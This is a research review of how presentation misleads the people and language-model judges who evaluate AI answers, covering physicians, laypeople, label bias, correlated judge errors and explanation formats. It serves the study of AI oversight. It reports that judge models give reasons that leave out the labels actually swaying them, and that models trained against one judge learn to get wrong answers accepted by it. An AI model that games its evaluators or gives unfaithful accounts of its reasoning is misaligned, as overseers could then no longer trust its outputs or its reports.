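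The researchers then gave the experts a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors. With it, between five and eight of them found invented citation details (the text names five, while a table counts eight). There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from looking a second time. The experts already had the knowledge and papers they needed to find these errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that they missed them at first because they were unfamiliar with this kind of error and because checking bibliographic details takes a lot of effort.

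Experience with AI doesn't replace knowledge of the subject, either. In an earlier phase of the study, an AI developer and a domain expert assessed an answer about tests of a microphone array. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail, while the expert saw that it left out the first and most important round of tests.

Lawyers also fail to check citations, although their work depends on them. The court incidents described earlier involved hundreds of attorneys. But such counts can't show whether lawyers are more careful than laypeople, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group made.

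### Laypeople, students and physicians

Laypeople may barely distinguish accurate medical answers from inaccurate ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants gave low-accuracy answers from GPT-3, a very old model, an average trust rating of 4.06. They gave high-accuracy AI answers 4.26 and doctors' answers 3.85. The ratings for the two kinds of AI answer differed by only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

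The largest comparison of laypeople and clinicians concerns skin disease. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 people without medical training decide whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier's predictions were right for ten of the 12 photographs and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, which is now an old model.

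| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more in both cases. It rarely included made-up symptoms, but it often applied vague criteria to features that were only partly visible. For example, a wrong melanoma prediction was supported with the claim that the two halves of the mole didn't match. By these figures, laypeople would be more accurate with written explanations than with predictions alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

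Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name the disease in a photograph. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

The physicians' results aren't strong evidence that they resisted bad advice. Their task was much harder than the laypeople's, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy therefore couldn't have dropped by 21 points, as the laypeople's did. The 320 medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. Columbia DBMI reports that the students deferred noticeably more to wrong advice than the physicians did.

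The physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, particularly if it came with a written explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best when the AI gave only a prediction, and that the users who deferred most were those who did worst without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience rate the same 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

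| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. The benefit of long experience appeared only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong. The suggestions were categories with no explanation, so fluent text did not cause these results. People can defer to an AI's verdict even without a persuasive presentation, as they did when Danry and colleagues showed them a simple true-or-false label.

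Expertise may also reduce the benefit of good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the gains.

### When physicians get wrong advice

Training physicians to evaluate AI output doesn't make them immune to its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to assess their answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors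 into three of the six recommendations.

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the share of correct first diagnoses on the other three was about 29 points lower in the group with flawed advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

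The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect right advice helping the other group rather than wrong advice causing harm. But a study of 223 healthcare professionals did include a baseline, and wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

The trial in Pakistan also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the training evidently left room for improvement. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with a similar design, gave 72 AI-trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Those who also saw warnings about its accuracy scored 7.6 points higher.

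In other studies, experts have resisted errors much better. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed cases with predictions from an image model. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and adopting it worsened the pathologist's diagnosis in only 12 of those. The pathologists were doing familiar work and could examine the evidence directly, which may explain why so few errors misled them. The study also tested predictions from images rather than written answers.

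*A large language model for complex cardiology care* found that general cardiologists caught hallucinations most of the time in written answers from AMIE, a medical language model. The paper describes many of these hallucinations as mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the answers, but that figure leaves out any they missed.

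### Sources that persuade specialists

Specialists can read a technical source that a layperson would have to take on trust. This should help them reject irrelevant citations, but it could also make them more confident in a wrong answer if the source seems to fit.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this with 46 dermatology physicians and CORA, a system that used the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout to answer questions using dermatology guidelines and a textbook. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answers with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

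Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The more interesting cases are those where the physician and CORA had disagreed and one of them was right:

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Switched to CORA's right answer | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

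The physicians followed CORA's wrong answers far less often than its right ones when no passage seemed to support the answer, but at similar rates when one did. Chanda and colleagues think a passage about the right disease or drug can look like support even when it doesn't establish the answer.

The physician was right and CORA was wrong in only 48 decisions, so the percentages in the last column are rough. The researchers also didn't control whether the passages seemed supportive. Physicians who already doubted their own answers might have been more inclined to see support for CORA's, and some wrong answers were probably more plausible than others. The source's reputation can't explain the pattern, because the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbook.

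The physicians also made mistakes by rejecting advice. They turned down a correct answer from CORA 61 times, and switched from their own correct answer to an incorrect one from CORA 17 times. The published counts imply that CORA was right on 87.5% of these questions, so the physicians would have done better by copying every answer than they did by using their judgement.

*AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Umerenkov and colleagues found explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors. It also describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

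These results show that technical evidence can persuade specialists, but not that it persuades them more than it persuades laypeople. Testing that would require giving both groups the same wrong answers, with both technical and plain justifications. Xu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since written explanations helped the physicians least and swayed the laypeople most, but the two groups did different tasks.

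### What extra minutes can buy

The value of extra time depends on how well an evaluator can recognise an error. Suppose an answer makes n claims, one of which is wrong, and each takes m minutes to check. A grader who checks them in random order for T minutes, and recognises the wrong claim with probability q after checking it, catches the error with probability

$$P = q \times \min\left(1, \frac{T}{nm}\right)$$

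Take five claims that need three minutes each, and suppose an expert recognises the error 90% of the time and a novice 40%.

| Time available | Novice catches the error | Expert catches the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 8% | 18% |
| 9 minutes | 24% | 54% |
| 15 minutes or more | 40% | 90% |

A researcher who gave graders three minutes would conclude that expertise makes a 10-point difference, while one who gave them 15 would find a 50-point difference. After 15 minutes, more time helps neither grader. An expert who can guess which claim is suspicious and checks it first would do much better when time is short, catching the error 90% of the time within three minutes, and someone who already knows the answer would need almost no time.

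Wen and colleagues gave graders on the reading task three minutes for passages that take about 15 minutes to read, so the graders' high error rates may be a poor guide to how people would do with enough time.

More time doesn't always remove the problem. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and could use conventional resources, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. An earlier trial of GPT-4, described in HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*, allowed 60 minutes for up to six cases. The two trials used different physicians, cases and advice, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the extra time.

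Parrish and colleagues' debate studies offer limited evidence on whether more time helps. Judges had 90 seconds in the first study and up to five minutes in the follow-up. When they chose an answer, they were right somewhat more often in the follow-up. But the follow-up used only the more accurate judges and let them abstain, so the extra time may not explain any of the improvement.

Programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study spent longer on the wrong assertions they caught than on the ones they missed, but this doesn't show that having more time available would help. Looking longer may have helped the programmers find the errors, or they may have slowed down because they had already noticed something odd.

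People are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A fixed time limit therefore puts more pressure on an evaluator when the answer is dense or its sources are long.

### Fatigue and denser tasks

Long sessions could make evaluators rely more on surface features, because checking answers takes effort. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in *Plausibility as Failure*, a small qualitative study. Three evaluators and two analysts, all communication researchers from one Portuguese university, judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat to 23 prompts over three rounds.

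The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality. They also confused the criteria they were given, for example by marking an answer down for correctness when they wanted more depth. In the last round, the prompts were about things that didn't exist. One asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that the charter didn't exist, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field. The researchers considered this list speculative and misleading, but none of the evaluators reported it.

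Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators leaned more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. Evaluators and analysts reported feeling overloaded. But the questions and the evaluation forms changed in every round, so the study can't isolate the effect of density or fatigue. The workload also became lighter in some ways, as the number of prompts fell from ten in the first round to six in the last and the form became simpler. A copying mistake spoiled the references in the first round, so there is no baseline for judging whether evaluators came to rely on references more. The study didn't vary the time available.

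The NASA scientists' 34-question checklist helped them find errors, but they also found it tiring. Evaluators may not be able to keep up a thorough procedure through a full day of grading, even if it works in a single session. But Fan and colleagues' participants became slightly less trusting over 40 questions, so people don't necessarily get more lenient as they go on.

Most studies use a single time limit and one kind of evaluator, so few can estimate how expertise, time and a particular cue interact. For example, citations might fool a hurried specialist but not one with an hour to read them, while a layperson might be fooled in both cases. Researchers can't test this by comparing averages from separate studies.

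Such an experiment would need to be large. With equal groups and one judgement per person, estimating how differently a cue affects experts and novices takes about four times as many people as estimating its average effect with the same precision, and estimating how much extra time changes that difference takes about 16 times as many. Most physician studies are far too small for this. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, with 42 physicians, could not determine whether seniority affected how much they benefited from AI help (p = 0.10).

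## Are people and language-model judges fooled by the same features?

People and LLM judges share some weaknesses. For example, both rate a wrong answer higher when it comes with a plausible explanation. But confident wording seems to mislead people more than LLM judges, and bad grammar used to lower LLM judges' ratings far more than people's.

Few studies have shown the same answers to both people and language-model judges. Wu and Aji did so in a 2023 experiment. Guiming Chen and colleagues also compared people and models in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). According to *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), Chen's study found that misinformation and signs of authority could sway both. The models in the Wu and Chen studies are now very old.

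### The same comments under different labels

In January 2026, Nahar and colleagues had 505 Americans read 32 short comments on news stories and rate how logical each one was, from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should keep fearing snakes because they always have. Each participant saw either the same author label on every comment or no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels.

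| Evaluator | Sound comments | Flawed comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | about 3.8 | 2.40 | about 1.4 |
| People, "AI" | about 3.8 | 2.53 | about 1.3 |
| People, "AI with human assistance" | about 3.8 | 2.59 | about 1.2 |
| People, "human with AI assistance" | about 3.8 | 3.37 | about 0.5 |
| People, "human" | about 3.8 | 3.35 | about 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all labels | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
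| GPT-5.2, all labels | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all labels | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

When people thought a human was the main author, they rated flawed comments almost a point higher but sound ones about the same. They seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, not just more generous. The "AI" label made little difference compared with no label, so people were not simply marking down AI text. Their confidence was similar under every label, so it didn't indicate when their judgment was worse.

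Nahar and colleagues suggest that people read less carefully when they trusted the author. The two groups that saw mainly human labels did finish about three minutes sooner, but that difference, only six seconds per comment, seems too small to explain such a large effect. It is also surprising that a label would affect only the flawed comments. The result needs replicating, especially because experts often disagree about which comments in this dataset are fallacious.

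The labels had little effect on the models' ratings. Ratings varied slightly with the label overall, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and the labels had no significant effect on the gap in ratings between sound and flawed comments. Asking the models to reason step by step or to act as experts didn't change this. The models reported higher confidence than people did, averaging between 4.0 and 4.7 out of 5.

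People who saw no label rated sound comments further above flawed ones than any of the models did, so resisting the labels didn't make the models better judges. This comparison is rough because evaluators may use the scale differently.

People and models also rated different fallacies as relatively convincing. For people these were hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, and for models they were appeals to nature and tradition. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people and models could therefore catch each other's mistakes, but they didn't test combining them.

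### Labels that judges don't mention

Labels had much more effect on older models that had to choose between two answers. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, with one answer labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. It chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label, and 42% when the researchers swapped the labels. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share fell from 58% to 42%. The labels never appeared in either model's reasons, which were about qualities such as clarity and completeness.

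*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label. The table shows how far the date labels shifted five of the judges, measured as above, and how often their explanations mentioned the dates.

| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual: mentioned | Stories: shift | Stories: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
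| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories without ever mentioning the dates. GPT-4o's figures are identical to those in *The Silent Judge*, so they may come from the same runs and shouldn't count as a replication.

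The effects of other labels varied widely. Describing one story's author as educated and the other's as uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B's judgments by 74 points, though only 13% of its explanations mentioned education. Judges favoured stories labelled as human-written over those labelled as AI-written, as did people in Nahar and colleagues' study. Gender labels had no consistent effect and appeared in none of the judges' explanations.

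Mentioning a feature in an explanation also doesn't prove that it influenced the choice. On factual answers, Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 25%, yet swapping the ethnicity labels changed Qwen's choices by only 3 points and Gemma's by 0. A developer who searched the explanations for signs of bias would have flagged these two judges for ethnicity and missed GPT-4o's preference for recent dates.

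The instructions may have encouraged this mismatch. They put the choice before the reason, so a judge that followed them had already chosen when it began its explanation.

People can also be unaware of what swayed them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study who said that ChatGPT's thorough explanations had convinced them may also have been wrong about what swayed them. But the shoppers had no real reason to prefer one pair, so people may have more insight when they judge answers that differ in quality.

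It isn't clear why labels affected these judges but hardly affected the mostly newer models in Nahar and colleagues' study. The evaluation format may matter as much as the age of the models. A small influence from the labels can change the verdict when a judge sees two contrasting labels and has to pick a winner, but it may not change a rating by even one point when a judge rates one comment at a time.

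### When models and official graders disagree

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. Three people from Durham University had marked the same answers using a reference answer for each question.

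Without reference answers, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the people had given zero. With reference answers, this happened only twice. The 13 wrong answers were all to one-mark numerical questions, and they used scientific notation and suitable units. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models accepted them because they looked plausible.

Their published examples suggest another explanation, which is that the judge may have made the same assumptions as GPT-3.5. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 calculated the weight of the water, about 4.2 million newtons, but the reference answer of 28 million also included the air pressing down on it. Another asked how much water a man would have to evaporate to lose a certain amount of energy. GPT-3.5 answered 2.76 kg instead of 2.59 kg, roughly the difference that would result from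 using water's latent heat at boiling point instead of at body temperature. A judge that shared these assumptions would accept the answers however they were presented, and the researchers didn't vary the presentation.

The comparison also favoured the human markers because they always had the reference answers, so it can't show that people would have caught the 13 errors without those answers.

The models also made the opposite mistake. Nine answers that the people had given full marks received a zero from all five models, and the number rose to 12 when the models had the reference answers. Some of these answers differed from the reference only in rounding or wording. One correctly said that a soccer field was 9.361 yards longer than an American football field, where the reference said 9.4.

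An LLM judge disagreed far more with an official exam committee in Poland. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a legal judgment on a case. The exam committee marked the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis.

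| Writer | Total out of 100: committee | Total: GPT-4o | Use of law out of 30: committee | Use of law: GPT-4o | Language out of 10: committee | Language: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 11B (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three models failed by the committee's marks and passed easily by GPT-4o's. The committee and GPT-4o gave similar marks for language, except to Bielik, but very different marks for the use of law. The committee found citations of provisions that didn't exist or didn't apply. GPT-4o's totals for the best and worst judgments were only 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee.

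Polished writing seems to have impressed both kinds of evaluator at first. The committee thought the texts looked legally valid and found the flaws only on closer reading. Its members knew that AI had written the texts, which may have made them harsher, although they said it hadn't. The study used only three texts and one old judge model, so it gives little evidence of how current models would mark the exam.

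### Why agreement can mislead

An answer that five judges accept seems more trustworthy than one that only a single judge accepts, but how much more depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are right, and each judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. An answer that one judge accepts is right 75% of the time. If five judges err independently, they all accept 0.9⁵ = 59% of the right answers and 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the wrong ones, so an answer they all accept is right 99.6% of the time.

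Now suppose instead that a quarter of the wrong answers are deceptive and fool each judge 90% of the time, while the others fool each judge 10% of the time. Each judge still accepts 30% of the wrong answers overall, but the share that all five accept is now

$$0.25 \times 0.9^5 + 0.75 \times 0.1^5 \approx 14.8\%$$

An answer that all five judges accept is now right only 80% of the time, barely better than the 75% for an answer that a single judge accepts. A majority of the judges still accepts about 25% of the wrong answers, compared with 16% if their errors were independent.

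Language-model judges can make many of the same errors. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (November 2026), Yue and Vance had four small open-weight models (Qwen3.5-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Gemma-4-12B and OLMo-2-13B) grade short answers to factual questions. They made each judge strict enough to accept only 35% of the answers, so the judges rejected many correct ones. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 61% to 88% of the time, depending on the judge and the questions, compared with only 16% to 36% when the first judge accepted it.

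On one set of questions, most of the other judges also rejected 83% of the right answers that Qwen3.5-9B rejected. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected figure would be about 45%, based on their individual rejection rates.

The judges shared a tendency to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. Even with a fifth judge added, the majority vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers of this kind in the training questions. When Yue and Vance trained two models with these verdicts as the reward, the models learned to answer "I don't know" for 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

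All of these errors are rejections of right answers, and judges may overlap less in the wrong answers they accept. After Yue and Vance trained models against a particular judge, that judge accepted the models' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. A second judge can therefore catch some of the wrong answers that a model has learned to get past the first.

Larger models share errors too, as the 13 physics answers show. Yeadon and colleagues also averaged the five models' marks on 771 university exam questions. The average was off by 21.6% of the available marks, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.5 alone (20.2%).

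Evaluators can also give similar marks without agreeing on which work is better. Yeadon and colleagues had language models mark sets of physics essays. Showing the models examples marked by people cut the average error of their combined mark from 13.4 points out of 100 to 3.2, but the correlation between the models' ranking and the people's was still only 0.03. The models had apparently learned what a typical mark looked like. The human markers' rankings hardly agreed with each other either, with an average correlation of 0.05, so there was no reliable ranking for the models to match.

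A model's agreement with itself is also weak evidence that its answers are correct. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical errors from a set that physicians had confirmed. This held after the researchers accounted for benchmark scores, though ten models are too few to show why.

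### Features compared

The table summarizes the evidence on each feature. Most rows compare separate experiments, often with models of different ages, so the last column is a judgement rather than a measured result. "Unknown" means nobody has properly tested one of the two groups, or the tests were too different to compare.

| Feature | People | LLM judges | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanation | Wrong verdicts became more persuasive | Most judges accepted more wrong answers | Shared |
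| Hedges | Accepted fewer answers, right or wrong | Most judges did the same | Shared |
| Human author label | Rated flawed comments higher | Older models favoured it, newer ones barely reacted | Shared, at least with older models |
| Confident wording | Missed more errors than in cautious text | Accepted no more wrong answers | Mainly human |
| Bad grammar | Lowered ratings slightly | GPT-4 and Claude-1 penalised it more than major errors | Mainly model, in 2023 |
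| Jargon and vagueness | Usually preferred plain, specific answers | Favoured vague answers, and to a lesser extent jargon, more than people did | Mainly model, for preference |
| Length alone | More confident, but longer explanations also gave more reasons | Generic extra text didn't increase acceptance | Unknown |
| Citations | Usually trusted answers slightly more | Some models became more sceptical of true claims | Unknown |
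| Selective truth | Often chose wrong answers despite genuine quotations | True but irrelevant passages sometimes misled them | Unknown |
| Skipped proof steps | No direct test | Often failed to notice missing steps | Unknown |
| Hard-to-read code | Took longer to read | Random names slightly increased acceptance | Unknown |
| Recent date label | No direct test | Older models favoured it | Unknown |

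## What makes evaluators rely less on presentation?

A useful remedy lowers the false positive rate without just making the evaluator stricter. Developers can change what evaluators see, give them more information, change how they judge, or train the models that write or grade the answers.

### Changing what appears with the answer

Standardising the format of answers hardly helped the LLM judge in *RealMath-Eval*. Style control on leaderboards adjusts the scores only after people have voted.

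Developers can also change the explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Most participants could follow the problems but not solve them. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned $0.25 for each correct verdict. There were five groups of 25 people, who saw one of the following:

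- **Answer only.**
- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that DeepSeek-R1 generated before answering.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument for the answer, written afterwards by DeepSeek-V3.
- **Two-sided explanation:** arguments for and against the answer, also by DeepSeek-V3.

The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

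| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

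In Palod and colleagues' study, only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, and only by about 4 points. People who saw a trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, and they accepted many more right ones. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them.

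The two-sided explanation had the best results. Compared with the answer alone, it lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% and raised acceptance of right ones, with almost no change in the criterion. A reader who can't solve a problem may not think of an objection, and the argument against the answer supplies one. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error on a difference between two groups is about 7 points, and the drop in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

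The benefit of two-sided explanations seemed to depend on what people knew. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 57% with two-sided explanations and 47% with the answer alone. Among those who said they already knew the answer, accuracy was 62% with two-sided explanations and 80% with the answer alone, though these figures are based on few judgements.

People's ratings did not reliably show which explanations helped them judge answers correctly. They most often rated the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% of the time), although a different model had written it afterwards. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%).

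### When the AI is usually right

False trust depends on how often the AI is right as well as on how people judge. With θ for the share of answers that are right, and H and F for the hit and false positive rates as before,

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-\theta)F}{\theta H + (1-\theta)F}$$

When half the answers are right, this reduces to F/(H + F). The two-sided explanation scored best because it had the lowest F and a reasonably high H. If 90% of the answers were right and acceptance rates stayed the same, false trust would be between 7% and 9% in all five groups.

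The base rate also affects which explanation gives the most accurate verdicts. The table uses the same acceptance rates for every base rate, though people might become more lenient with an AI they knew to be reliable.

| What people saw | Accuracy if 50% are right | Accuracy if 75% are right | Accuracy if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53% | 57% | 59% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 66% | 71% |
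| Reasoning trace | 60% | 68% | 72% |
| Two-sided explanation | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| Nothing, accepting every answer | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Once more than about 64% of the answers are right, even the one-sided explanation leads to more accurate verdicts than the two-sided one, and accepting every answer is more accurate still. Someone who can't solve the problems should then defer to the AI if all errors are equally bad, but they will never catch a wrong answer that way.

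*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar remedy. In the study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Before choosing an answer, they chatted with GPT-3.5, an old model that was right 75% of the time. They all knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read model-written arguments for both answers.

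People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant. Neither group beat the model's own 75%. When the model's initial answer was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than the others. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs replicating.

These two findings are compatible, because the model's answer was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. A 16-point improvement on that quarter, with no change on the rest, would raise overall accuracy by 4 points. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same improvement on its wrong answers would raise overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, a difference most experiments would miss.

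Arguments for both sides also made people's probability estimates less accurate overall (a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). People who read them moved less towards the model's answer, and forecasters tend to do worse when they doubt a model that is usually right.

Even with some help, people across the two groups reached the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, GPT-3.5 had produced arguments for the right answer during the chat. In another 40, people had noticed contradictions in its replies, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. If a model's false beliefs were consistent, people would have fewer contradictions to notice.

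In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and others, people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the published version of the study by Recchia and colleagues, reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6). People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy helps less as models come to know more of what people know.

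### Giving evaluators more to check with

Time to look things up could help people who lack the relevant knowledge. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers each assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions in the same four fields. The answers were right 75% of the time. Participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without using other AI systems. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

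Giving people research questions made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, subject experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. People who had the research questions moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as the others did, but moved less towards its right ones.

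Online research raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Finding no contradiction is weak evidence if the searcher wouldn't recognise one, as might often happen with a layperson reading about surgery or evidence law. The researchers note that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods, such as debates over several turns, or about expert evaluators.

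A critique points to a particular place where the answer might be wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model, to write such critiques of code. They first paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one. Contractors then rated different critiques of these programs, which was easier because they knew which bugs a good critique should mention. Finally, the researchers trained CriticGPT on the ratings using reinforcement learning.

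CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more false ones, so changing the critic's length setting works much like moving its criterion for reporting a bug. Pairing people with the critic also seems to have improved discrimination between real and false bugs. The pairs found about as many problems as the critic alone but reported fewer false ones, because people deleted some of the critic's comments.

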